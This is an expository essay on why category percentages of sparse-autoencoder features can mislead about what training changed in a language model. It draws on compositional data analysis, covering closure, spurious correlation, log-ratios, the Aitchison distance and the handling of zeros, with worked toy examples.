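# Why proportions of interpretable feature categories can mislead about what training changed

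## How feature-category breakdowns are made

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from its internal activity. For large language models, a common method splits that activity into thousands of components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as Python code, apologies, legal disclaimers or bullet points. Researchers sort the features into categories such as style, safety or code and calculate each category's percentage of the total. They can then compare the breakdowns from before and after a round of training, but a fall in a category's percentage does not show that training weakened it. Percentages sum to 100, so when one category's share grows, the combined share of the others must shrink, even if training did not affect them. If style rises from 20% to 35% and safety falls from 25% to 20%, training may have strengthened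 style without weakening safety.

Geochemists studying the composition of rocks and microbiome researchers studying the mix of bacteria in a gut have the same difficulty, and both fields have developed methods for it. How far those methods apply to language models depends on how researchers produce the percentages.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 XL, this list has 1,600 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, so it spreads each concept over many entries.

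A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger stock. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, give the standard form:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

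The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer vector $\mathbf{f}$. The ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero, so each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is either zero or a positive strength. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$. Each direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is a feature (some researchers say "latent"). The full set of features is the dictionary, and the number of features is its width. A feature is active, or fires, on a token when its entry in $\mathbf{f}$ is above zero.

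Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all feature strengths, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. Only a few features are therefore active on each token, and their average number is called L0. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 XL with an L0 of about 50, so about 0.3% of the features are active on a typical token.

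L0 depends at least as much on the dictionary as on the model. A larger $\alpha$ lowers L0. A popular variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains the dictionary sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. Ferrao and colleagues used two existing dictionaries, one for each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The one with about 65,000 features had an L0 of 73, and the one with about 16,000 had an L0 of 130.

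### From features to categories

The training procedure numbers the features but doesn't name them. Most groups can't name tens of thousands of features by hand, so a language model does it, usually in two steps.

In the first step, a language model writes a description of each feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, groups documents by how strongly the feature fires in them and samples from every group, including the documents in which it never fires. The researchers cut each document down to a snippet around the token where the feature is strongest, and put angle brackets around every token on which it exceeds 10% of its overall maximum. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, reads the snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, the researchers give it to the same model with a batch of documents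 and ask how strongly the feature fires in each one. The score is the rank correlation between the model's guesses and the actual activations.

A language model then sorts the descriptions, following a second prompt. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a list of feature numbers and descriptions and has it judge whether each feature is safety-related. Ferrao and colleagues took their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and had an older DeepSeek model judge separately whether each concerns alignment (ethics, deception, harm, refusals) and whether it concerns formatting. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, had GPT-5.4-mini pick exactly one of seven categories, including "Collateral" for whatever fits nowhere else. In all three cases the sorting model sees only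 the description, so it cannot detect when a description is wrong.

Some groups give human annotators a larger role. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the features and then had two annotators review 500 per layer, with 14% disagreement overall. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o only suggests categories. Two experts decide independently (they agreed on 84.2% of features), and a third resolves disagreements. Under the study's written guidelines, annotators choose the dominant category when several apply. A breakdown that sums to 100% needs some rule of this kind, because a feature that fires on code comments about passwords cannot count fully as both code and security.

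### Four different percentages

With the labels in place, "30% of the features are style features" can still mean at least four things.

- The *dictionary share* is the number of style features divided by the number of features in the dictionary. Researchers usually leave out dead features, the ones that never fire. How often a live feature fires makes no difference.
- The *active share* takes one token at a time. It divides the number of active style features by the number of all active features, and then averages over tokens.
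- The *strength share* does the same with strengths in place of counts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define it for a single feature $i$ on input $x$ as $\rho_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / \sum_j |f_j(x)|$, under the name "dominance". Adding up $\rho_i$ over all style features gives the share of the category.
- The *selected share* starts from a subset. The researcher picks out the features that changed most between two models and counts categories among those only.

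A toy dictionary might have ten features: two for style, three for safety and five for code. On each token of a ten-token text, exactly two features fire, a style feature with strength 1 and a second feature with strength 3. The second is a safety feature on four tokens and a code feature on the other six. After some training, the three features that have changed most are the two style features and one code feature.

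| | Style | Safety | Code | Total | Style's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20% |
| Active features, over all tokens | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 50% |
| Summed strength | 10 | 12 | 18 | 40 | 25% |
| Features that changed most | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |

Style features make up a fifth of this dictionary, half of the active features, a quarter of the total activation strength and two thirds of the features that changed. All four figures are correct. Even the ranking of categories depends on the measure, with code ahead of style in share of the dictionary and of activation strength, but behind it in share of active features and of features that changed.

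The dictionary share and the active share differ in real dictionaries for the same reasons. A feature's firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and these rates vary widely. The average rate in a dictionary is L0 divided by the width, or about 0.3% for the GPT-2 XL dictionaries above. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. One such feature counts once in the dictionary share but as much as more than thirty average features in the active share. Which of two categories is larger can therefore depend on the measure. In the 65,000-feature dictionary of Ferrao and colleagues, style features outnumber alignment features, but alignment features make up more of the active ones.

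Activation strength is also unevenly distributed across features. Zhang and Wang looked at hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. The ten features that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30% in some. Relabelling a single feature near the top of that list could visibly shift a category's strength share while barely changing its dictionary share.

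The subset used to calculate selected shares can be very small. Each of Chopra's percentages is based on 10 to 50 features, and with ten features, changing one label can shift a percentage by ten points.

### Comparing a model before and after training

A before-and-after comparison needs a second set of activations, and researchers have to decide which dictionary to read them with.

The method that takes the least compute is to train a dictionary on the original model, freeze it, and apply it to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that they fine-tuned on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems. The 100 features that shifted most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-shifted features to zero quickly ruined the model's performance on a mathematics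 test, while zeroing random features did little harm, so the shifted features do seem related to the skill. This method is convenient because feature numbers and labels stay the same across both models. However, it relies on each direction still representing the same concept after training, and the dictionary has no feature for a concept that the training created.

Training a new dictionary for each model removes that limitation, but features can then no longer be matched one by one. Separately trained dictionaries number their features differently and may contain different features. Across nine models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only about half to two thirds of a dictionary's features recurred in a separately trained one. The comparison between models therefore relies entirely on the percentage of features in each category.

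*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Three go straight from image to action. The other four also learn to predict what will happen next, either only during training or also while the robot is running. Mai, Zhu and Do trained separate TopK dictionaries for each policy, one for each kind of internal signal, and sorted the live features into memorised (tied to a few particular episodes), reactive (tied to the current situation) and predictive (tied to later states or actions). A small statistical classifier, rather than a language model, assigned these types from seven measurements, such as how many episodes a feature fires in and how closely its direction resembles later states. They trained the classifier on a sample they had checked by hand.

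In the policies that produce actions directly, between 0.3% and 1.2% of live features were predictive. The other four policies had more. Mai and colleagues took this as a sign that learning to predict the future affects a policy's internal representations, though they call the evidence associative and the labels weak. The table gives their results for the signal that carries the imagined future. The last column is the product of the two before it.

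| Policy | Dead features | Live features | Predictive share | Predictive features, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 3.9% | 11,811 | 5.9% | 700 |
| LingBot-VA | 2.4% | 5,997 | 53.2% | 3,190 |
| FastWAM | 94.0% | 246 | 7.3% | 18 |
| VLA-JEPA | 38.1% | 2,537 | 16.9% | 430 |

LingBot-VA ranks first by both the share and the number of predictive features. FastWAM has a larger predictive share than Cosmos, but Cosmos has nearly forty times as many predictive features. The count isn't clearly the better measure, because it partly reflects how the SAE training went. The figures imply a dictionary of about 12,300 features for Cosmos and 4,100 for FastWAM, and most of FastWAM's features died in training. This comparison is also between differently built policies, not one policy at two points in training, but retraining a dictionary after fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity.

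The remaining design trains one dictionary on both models together. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, write this sparse crosscoder as

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma\Big(\sum_m W_m \mathbf{h}_m + \mathbf{b}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_m = D_m \mathbf{z}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_m$ is the activation vector of model $m$ on a given token and $\sigma$ is the function that keeps the list of active features short. All models feed into a single list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, and each has its own decoder $D_m$ to rebuild its own activations from that list. A feature therefore has one strength per token and a separate direction in every model. The shared list settles the matching problem, and it leaves open which of the models is using a feature, something researchers usually infer from the size of the feature's direction in each decoder.

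In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models from the same starting point and on the same data, some by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions) and others by reinforcement learning (reward for correct answers). They then built crosscoders for these models and concluded that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds many specialised features, while reinforcement learning makes smaller changes and largely preserves what was already there.

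Researchers use category percentages as evidence of what training changed. Ferrao and colleagues report that preference training (training on which of two answers people like better) more than doubled the share of style features and cut the share of alignment features roughly in half. They count this, along with an intervention test, as evidence that such training rewards presentation over substance. Chopra found that, after fine-tuning on tasks with no programming, code was the largest category among the changed features in the later layer, and inferred that fine-tuning disturbs more than its target.

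Each of these statements about what happened inside a model is based on a fraction whose denominator can also change. A change in a category's share therefore doesn't show by itself what changed in the model. Style's share rises if style features fire more often, but it can also rise if they fire exactly as before and other features fire less often, or if the dictionary or the labels differ between the two measurements.

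## Why a rise in one share forces falls in the others

### Dividing by the total

Statisticians call a category breakdown a composition. *Lecture Notes on Compositional Data Analysis* (Pawlowsky-Glahn, Egozcue and Tolosana-Delgado, 2011) defines a composition as a list of positive numbers, called parts, that carry only relative information. Because only relative sizes matter, 20, 30 and 50 is the same composition as 200, 300 and 500. Closure turns a composition into shares by dividing each part by the total, so that the shares sum to 1, or to 100 in percentages.

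If category $i$ has amount $x_i$ and all categories together have the total $T$, its share is $p_i = x_i / T$. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and comparing the values before and after training gives

$$\Delta \ln p_i = \Delta \ln x_i - \Delta \ln T$$

where $\Delta$ means "after minus before". A value of zero means no change, and a doubling and a halving have the same size with opposite signs.

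A category's share therefore rises only if the category grows faster than the total. If safety features become 10% more active while the total grows by 50%, their share falls by about 27%, since 1.1/1.5 is about 0.73. Gu, Chiaromonte and Silverman (2025), in *Sparse Bayesian Partially Identified Models for Sequence Count Data*, derive the same identity for gut bacteria. They point out that the last term, the change in the total, is the same for every category, so converting amounts to shares loses only one number, however many categories there are. Anyone who knows how much the total changed can use the shares to recover the change in every category.

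### Two outcomes with the same percentages

Suppose an average of 100 features are active on each token of a test text. Of these, 20 are persona features (which respond to the character the model is playing), 30 are code features and 50 are something else. The table shows two possible outcomes of fine-tuning the model, with each share calculated from the average counts.

| | Persona | Code | Other | Total | Shares |
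|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 20%, 30%, 50% |
| After, outcome A | 80 | 32 | 48 | 160 | 50%, 20%, 30% |
| After, outcome B | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40 | 50%, 20%, 30% |

In outcome A, persona activity quadrupled, while code rose by only 7% and "other" fell by only 4%. In outcome B, persona activity didn't change, while code and "other" each fell by about three quarters. A researcher asking whether training had built up a persona or damaged the model's coding would give opposite answers in the two cases, but couldn't tell them apart from the percentage shares, which are identical.

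Each change in amount below equals, by the identity, the change in share plus the change in the total, apart from rounding.

| Change in logarithm | Share, A and B | Amount, A | Amount, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | +0.92 | +1.39 | 0 |
| Code | −0.41 | +0.06 | −1.32 |
| Other | −0.51 | −0.04 | −1.43 |
| Total | | +0.47 | −0.92 |

A and B are only two of the possibilities. The new shares fit any total $T$ after training, with $0.5T$ persona features, $0.2T$ code features and $0.3T$ other features. Persona grew if $T$ is above 40, code grew if it is above 150, and other grew if it is above about 167. With a total of 30, even persona would have shrunk, from 20 active features to 15, while its share rose from 20% to 50%. Whatever the total, persona grew relative to code, from two persona features for every three code features to five for every two. Log-ratio methods are based on comparisons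 of this kind.

Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues discuss an example from geology, a 2005 study of a sandstone and the younger sand that formed from it. Quartz is durable, so geologists expect its percentage to rise as sand weathers and the percentages of feldspar and rock fragments to fall. In this study, quartz instead fell from 53% to 37%, while feldspar rose from 41% to 53% and rock fragments from 6% to 10%. For every 100 grams of sandstone, the sand may have kept all the quartz and gained 35 grams of feldspar and 8 grams of rock fragments. Or it may have kept all the feldspar, lost 25 grams of quartz and gained 2 grams of rock fragments. Both give the same percentages, to within rounding.

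Outside evidence can show which amounts changed when the shares alone can't. In *Compositional Data Analysis*, the statistician John Aitchison imagines a planter of water, soil and seed in which the share of water rises overnight from one half to two thirds. Rain could have doubled the water, or wind could have blown away half the soil and half the seed. The shares fit both explanations, but rattling windows and an empty rain gauge would point to wind.

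For a language model, the outside evidence is often easy to get. In the persona example the total is L0, which a researcher has to know, at least implicitly, to calculate the shares. Whether L0 is 160 or 40 would show which of the two outcomes occurred, unless the measuring procedure fixes the total in advance.

Collecting more text does not make up for not knowing the total. In *Scale Reliant Inference*, Nixon, Letourneau and colleagues (2022) prove that when measurements give the shares of a system but not its total, every estimate of a quantity that depends on the total is biased, and no method is guaranteed to converge on the right value as the data grow. Ten million tokens would give a more precise estimate of persona's 50% share than ten thousand, but A and B would be just as hard to tell apart.

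How much this matters depends on how much the total could plausibly have changed. If L0 changed by at most 10% and a category's share doubled, its amount grew by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.2, so the change in share is roughly the change in amount. A change in the total can more easily account for smaller changes in share. For example, if the total rose by 25%, safety's share would fall from 25% to 20% even if its amount stayed the same.

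In the preference-training study by Ferrao and colleagues, style's share more than doubled and alignment's roughly halved, so style grew at least about fourfold relative to alignment, regardless of how total activity changed. Alignment activity could have stayed level only if the total had roughly doubled, which would be a very large change in L0. The shares alone don't rule this out, but reporting L0 for both models would show whether it happened.

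### Correlations between unrelated categories

Researchers may also have many breakdowns, one for each text or each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), and ask which categories rise and fall together. Closure distorts the answer here too. The shares always sum to 1, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so the covariance of one share with the sum of all shares is zero. Splitting up that sum gives

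$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j) = -\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Because the shares sum to one, the covariances of one share with all the others add up to minus its own variance. If the share varies at all, at least one of those covariances must be negative, even if the underlying amounts are unrelated.

With two categories, the correlation between their shares is always exactly −1. With $D$ categories that vary independently and in the same way, each pair of shares has a correlation of $-1/(D-1)$, which is −0.5 for three categories and about −0.17 for seven, the number that Chopra used. So if persona's share tends to be high at the checkpoints where code's share is low, that is weak evidence that persona features are crowding out code features, because some negative correlation would appear anyway.

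Published work differs on whether the problem goes away with enough categories. *Compositional Covariance Shrinkage and Regularised Partial Correlations* (2022) gives some support for the idea. It examines a related artefact, a false partial correlation (the correlation left between two parts after allowing for the others) in log-ratios of data that were uncorrelated by construction. This correlation falls from 0.69 with three parts to 0.001 with 770. However, Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017) insist in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional* that the distortion of correlations cannot be removed by adding more parts.

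I think the persona example explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a researcher splits the "code" and "other" categories into 800 small ones that training doesn't affect, while "persona" quadruples from 20 to 80. The total rises from 100 to 160, so each of the 800 loses 37.5% of its share. Having many categories helps when they are all small and vary independently, because their fluctuations then mostly cancel in the total, but not when one large category changes. Feature breakdowns usually have few categories, some of them large.

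### Pearson's bones and Chayes's rocks

Statisticians have known about the underlying effect since 1897, when Karl Pearson published a paper on what he called spurious correlation. As Bacon-Shone and Grunsky, in *Compositional data*, recount, Pearson showed that if three quantities X, Y and Z are uncorrelated, the ratios X/Z and Y/Z will still be correlated. Whenever Z happens to be large, both ratios come out small. The approximate size of the effect is

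$$r \approx \frac{v_Z^2}{\sqrt{(v_X^2 + v_Z^2)(v_Y^2 + v_Z^2)}}$$

where $v$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If all three quantities vary equally in this sense, $r$ is 0.5.

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with three bones of the human skeleton. Even if someone groups the measurements in threes at random, so that the three bones come from different people, dividing two of them by the third produces a correlation of about 0.5 between the ratios. An exercise in the same textbook uses Pearson's data on skulls, with coefficients of variation of 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length even if the three measurements are uncorrelated, so a biologist who found that correlation would have learned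 nothing about how skulls grow.

Pearson divided by a separate measurement, but in a composition each part is divided by a total that includes it. The geologist Felix Chayes examined the consequences in a 1960 paper on variables with a constant sum. Rock analyses are normally reported as percentages by weight, and geologists were interpreting correlations between those percentages. Chayes showed that the constant sum forces some of these correlations to be negative, whatever the history of the rock.

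Chayes had no way to remove the effect. He and the statistician William Kruskal later proposed a test for whether the correlations in a set of percentages differ from those that closure alone would produce. Kork (1977), in *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions*, concluded that it was essentially impossible even to identify which amounts had been correlated before closure, however many variables and samples there were. According to Aitchison, most scientists ignored the warnings, and those who took them seriously spent years cataloguing distortions when they should have been looking for a better method. In the 1980s, he proposed working with ratios between parts.

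### Dropping a category

Researchers often exclude some features before they calculate percentages, such as those that nobody could label or those in a leftover category like Chopra's "Collateral". The remaining shares must still sum to 100%, so they all rise by a factor that differs from text to text. This can change the correlations between the remaining categories.

The next table gives the average number of active features per token in four invented texts. I chose the numbers so that the amounts of persona, code and other are uncorrelated with one another.

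| | Persona | Code | Other | Shares of persona and code | Shares without other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| Text 2 | 20 | 40 | 140 | 10%, 20% | 33%, 67% |
| Text 3 | 30 | 30 | 140 | 15%, 15% | 50%, 50% |
| Text 4 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 25%, 33% | 43%, 57% |

The correlation between persona and code is 0 in the amounts, +0.83 in the full shares, and −1 when the shares are recalculated without "other". The +0.83 is Pearson's effect. The amount of "other" varies a lot and changes the total, which moves the shares of persona and code up and down together. The sum rule still holds, because persona's share has a correlation of −0.94 with the share of "other". Without "other", only two categories remain, so when one share rises, the second must fall by the same amount.

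Adding categories causes the same problem. Greenacre (2021), in *Compositional data analysis*, uses the example of government spending on defence, the economy, health and education in 30 European countries. If the table also included social protection and culture, all four percentages would fall, by different proportions in different countries. The correlation between health and education would therefore change even though no country had changed its spending.

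Even the direction of a change can depend on which categories the researcher includes. In outcomes A and B, code's share falls from 30% to 20%. If the researcher leaves out persona, code's share rises from 37.5% to 40%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because code shrank relative to all active features but grew slightly relative to "other". The ratio of code to other rises from 0.60 to 0.67 in either calculation. Aitchison required this kind of stability, which correlations between shares lack: two scientists, one with all the parts and one with only some of them, should reach the same conclusions about the parts they have in common.

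### When shares are the right measure

Shares are still useful, because the question is often how a total is divided. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (Firth and Sammut, 2023) lists standard uses, including the vote shares of political parties and the fractions of a day that people spend asleep or sitting down. A party with 40% of the vote has that share whether turnout was high or low. Greenacre's spending figures are in different currencies and come from countries of very different sizes, so percentages are a sensible way to compare the countries' priorities.

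For a language model, the matching question is what fraction of the active features are persona features, and shares answer it fully. The fraction after training is 50% in both A and B, so someone who inspects active features at random will find that about half are persona features in either case. The mistake is to infer from code's smaller share of the active features that code features are less active, which is false in A. Nixon and colleagues build this distinction into their theory by asking whether the quantity a researcher wants would change if the total changed but the shares did not. Shares are enough if that quantity would stay the same.

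Shares also track amounts when the total is constant. A day always has 24 hours, so $\Delta \ln T$ is zero and a 10% rise in the share of sleep is a 10% rise in hours slept. The forced fall in other shares is also a real fall in amounts, since an extra hour of sleep leaves one hour less for other activities. Shares may not track amounts when only the measuring procedure holds the total constant. Gu and colleagues warn that microbiome researchers who divide by the total and then treat the results as amounts are assuming, usually without evidence, that every gut holds the same quantity of microbes. For a language model, the equivalent assumption is that training left the total unchanged, which researchers can often check.

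Firth and Sammut go further and argue for analysing shares directly, without first taking the logarithm of each measurement. Shares can be added, so if persona has 50% and code has 20%, the two together have 70%. A category that never fires can have a share of zero, whereas the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. Both properties help with category breakdowns, which sum over many features and sometimes contain empty categories. They make the allocation easier to estimate and explain, but the shares still don't show the total.

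A researcher may want to remove one cause of variation in the total and keep the others. For example, a long document produces more feature activity than a short one for reasons unrelated to training. Dividing by the number of tokens removes only this effect of length, whereas dividing by the total number of active features also removes any change in how many features fire on each token. In the persona example, dividing by tokens gives 80 persona features per token in outcome A and 20 in outcome B.

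## Log-ratios and what they can say

Closure changes every part of a composition but not the ratio between any two parts, so John Aitchison proposed analysing the ratios. He presented this method to the Royal Statistical Society in January 1982 and expanded it into a book in 1986. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 1982 paper used four data sets, three from geology and one on household budgets, with between three and ten parts each. Breakdowns of language-model features have about as many parts.

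Aitchison then took the logarithm of each ratio. Ratios tend to have a long tail of high values, and logarithms shorten that tail, so a few very large ratios have less influence on averages and regressions.

In the persona example, code rose relative to "other" by a factor of 1.11 (0.11 in logarithms) in both outcome A and outcome B.

### Aitchison's two principles

The first principle, scale invariance, is that multiplying every part by the same positive number must not change the result. In *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis*, Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández (2016) build this into their definition of a composition as the set of all vectors $k\mathbf{w}$ with $k > 0$, which form a ray from the origin. Closure rescales a vector to the point on its ray where the parts sum to 1.

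Outcomes A and B also lie on the same ray, so every scale-invariant method gives the same result for both, and no calculation with ratios can show which one happened. Aitchison's method leaves the total unknown and restricts the analysis to questions whose answers don't depend on it.

The second principle, subcompositional coherence, is Aitchison's requirement that two scientists who study overlapping sets of parts should agree about the parts they share. Greenacre and colleagues show that correlations between shares can violate it, using a survey of 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland. When they calculate shares over all 52 elements, lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of +0.48. When they keep only the nine rare earth elements and recalculate the shares, the correlation is −0.34. Recalculating the shares does not change the ratio of lanthanum to yttrium in any sample.

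However, ratios don't recover the correlation between the original amounts. Aitchison's substitute is the variance of the log-ratio of two parts, which is zero when one part is always the same multiple of the other. In the soil survey, the log-ratio of samarium to ytterbium has the lowest variance, 0.006, because nearly every sample has about 2.4 times as much samarium as ytterbium.

For the four invented texts of the previous section, the correlation between persona and code differed across the amounts, the full shares and the shares without "other". The variance of their log-ratio is 0.06 in all three cases. But this variance measures how far two categories are from being proportional, not how they correlate, and no value of it means that they are unrelated.

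### Three kinds of log-ratio

The *additive log-ratio* compares each part with one chosen part, the reference:

$$\mathrm{alr}_i(\mathbf{x}) = \ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\text{ref}}}$$

A composition with $D$ parts has $D-1$ log-ratios for any one reference part. Geochemists often choose silicon as the reference, which is abundant and has a fairly stable share across samples.

The *centred log-ratio* compares each part with the geometric mean of all the parts, so nobody has to choose a reference part:

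$$\mathrm{clr}_i(\mathbf{x}) = \ln\frac{x_i}{g(\mathbf{x})}, \qquad g(\mathbf{x}) = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_D)^{1/D}$$

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the parts' logarithms, so the centred log-ratios of a composition always sum to zero. If one of them rises, at least one other must fall, which is the same kind of constraint that makes shares hard to interpret.

A *balance* compares two groups of parts. If group $R$ has $r$ parts and group $S$ has $s$ parts, it is

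$$b = \sqrt{\frac{rs}{r+s}}\;\ln\frac{g(\mathbf{x}_R)}{g(\mathbf{x}_S)}$$

where $g(\mathbf{x}_R)$ is the geometric mean of the parts in $R$. To get a full set, a researcher splits all the parts into two groups, then splits each group again until every part is on its own. This gives $D-1$ balances, or isometric log-ratios. Other statisticians added them to Aitchison's methods in the 2000s. The square root only puts the balances on a common scale.

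The table gives all three for the persona example, with "other" as the reference for the additive log-ratios. Outcomes A and B have the same values after training. The last column gives the change calculated from unrounded values.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: persona to other | −0.92 | +0.51 | +1.43 |
| Additive: code to other | −0.51 | −0.41 | +0.11 |
| Centred: persona | −0.44 | +0.48 | +0.92 |
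| Centred: code | −0.04 | −0.44 | −0.41 |
| Centred: other | +0.48 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Balance: persona against code and other | −0.54 | +0.58 | +1.12 |
| Balance: code against other | −0.36 | −0.29 | +0.07 |

The Aitchison distance summarises how far apart two compositions are. It is the ordinary straight-line distance between their centred log-ratios:

$$d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \big(\mathrm{clr}_i(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{clr}_i(\mathbf{y})\big)^2}$$

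The distance between the model before and after training is 1.12. The two balances give the same distance, since $\sqrt{1.12^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 1.12$. "Isometric" means that distances are preserved in this way. The distance between outcomes A and B is zero.

The distance depends on relative changes, so rare categories have a large influence on it. Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández give an example with three parts. The distance from 98%, 1% and 1% to 97%, 0.2% and 2.8% is more than three times the distance from 30%, 20% and 50% to 20%, 30% and 50%. The first change moves no share by more than two percentage points, while the second moves two shares by ten points. A large Aitchison distance between two models may therefore come from categories that make up a tiny part of the activity.

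### Change relative to what?

Code's centred log-ratio falls by 0.41 in both outcomes, but in outcome A the number of active code features rose, from 30 to 32. Code fell only in comparison with the geometric mean, which went up from 31 to 50 because persona quadrupled. The identity for shares also works for log-ratios if a reference $r$ takes the place of the total:

$$\Delta \ln \frac{x_i}{r} = \Delta \ln x_i - \Delta \ln r$$

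For code in outcome A, this is 0.06 − 0.47 = −0.41.

The centred log-ratio is no improvement on the share here. Code's centred log-ratio falls by exactly as much as the logarithm of its share, because the shares after training are the same three numbers in a different order and so have the same geometric mean. In most data the two changes would differ, but a large rise in one category always lifts the average, which lowers the centred log-ratios of categories that haven't changed.

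The size and even the direction of code's change depend on the reference. All the figures below come from the same shares.

| Reference | Change in code's log-ratio | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Other | +0.11 | 1.11 |
| Persona | −1.32 | 0.27 |
| Geometric mean of all three categories | −0.41 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean of code and other | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean after splitting other into 20 equal categories | +0.04 | 1.04 |

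The number of active code features changed by a factor of 1.07 in outcome A and 0.27 in outcome B. In A, "other" hardly changed, so comparing code with "other" gives nearly the right answer. In B, persona didn't change, so comparing code with persona gives exactly the right answer. A log-ratio measures the change in a category's amount only if the amount in the reference category stayed constant, and we can't tell from the shares which category, if any, did.

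The last two rows of the table show that the centred log-ratio is not coherent. Dropping persona or splitting "other" into 20 equal categories that all change by the same factor turns code's fall into a small rise. Each of the 20 counts as much as persona in the average, so together they almost determine it. Two teams that label the same features at different levels of detail could therefore report opposite results for code.

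Greenacre prefers a version of the centred log-ratio that weights each part, which removes the effect of splitting. If the weights are the shares before training, code's centred log-ratio falls by 0.21, however many equal pieces "other" is split into. The reference is still an average, so a change in persona's share can move it.

### Categories with a count of zero

A category that never fires in a test text has no log-ratios, because zero has no logarithm. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so the other categories have no centred log-ratios. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) lists coherence as the main advantage of log-ratios and zeros as their main disadvantage.

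Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández treat zeros differently depending on their cause. A rounded zero is an amount too small for the instrument to detect, and a count zero is an event that happened not to occur in a limited sample. They recommend replacing both with small positive numbers. An essential zero is a true value, such as the working hours of someone without a job. They think replacing it makes no sense and would instead group the samples by which parts are zero and account for those groups in the analysis.

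Sparse autoencoders leave nearly all features at zero on any one token, and single-cell gene activity data are almost as sparse. Greenacre and colleagues used a data set of 12,611 cells and 29,015 genes in which 98.7% of the entries were zero. After they pooled cells of the same type from the same person and dropped genes with very few counts, 64% of the remaining entries were still zero. Summing a whole category over thousands of tokens removes most zeros from a feature breakdown, but a rare category may still be empty in a short text.

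The simplest repair is a pseudocount, a small number that the researcher adds to every count. A Bayesian replacement starts from a prior guess about the shares and updates it with the data. With the usual choice of prior, the Dirichlet distribution, the estimated share of category $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{x_i + a_i}{n + \sum_j a_j}$$

where $x_i$ is the category's count, $n$ is the total count and the numbers $a_i$ describe the prior. The estimate is never zero. Each $a_i$ acts as a pseudocount, so a researcher who fixes the prior in advance is still choosing a pseudocount. Greenacre and colleagues let the data determine its size. They pull the observed shares towards an equal split, by the amount that minimises the expected squared error, and report that this works much better than arbitrary pseudocounts.

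Suppose a text produces 1,000 feature activations both before and after training. Persona features account for 200 and code features for 300 both times. Weapons features go from 0 to 4, and "other" goes from 500 to 496.

| Replacement | Weapons relative to code | Change in code's centred log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocount of 1 | 5 times higher | −0.40 |
| Pseudocount of 0.5 | 9 times higher | −0.55 |
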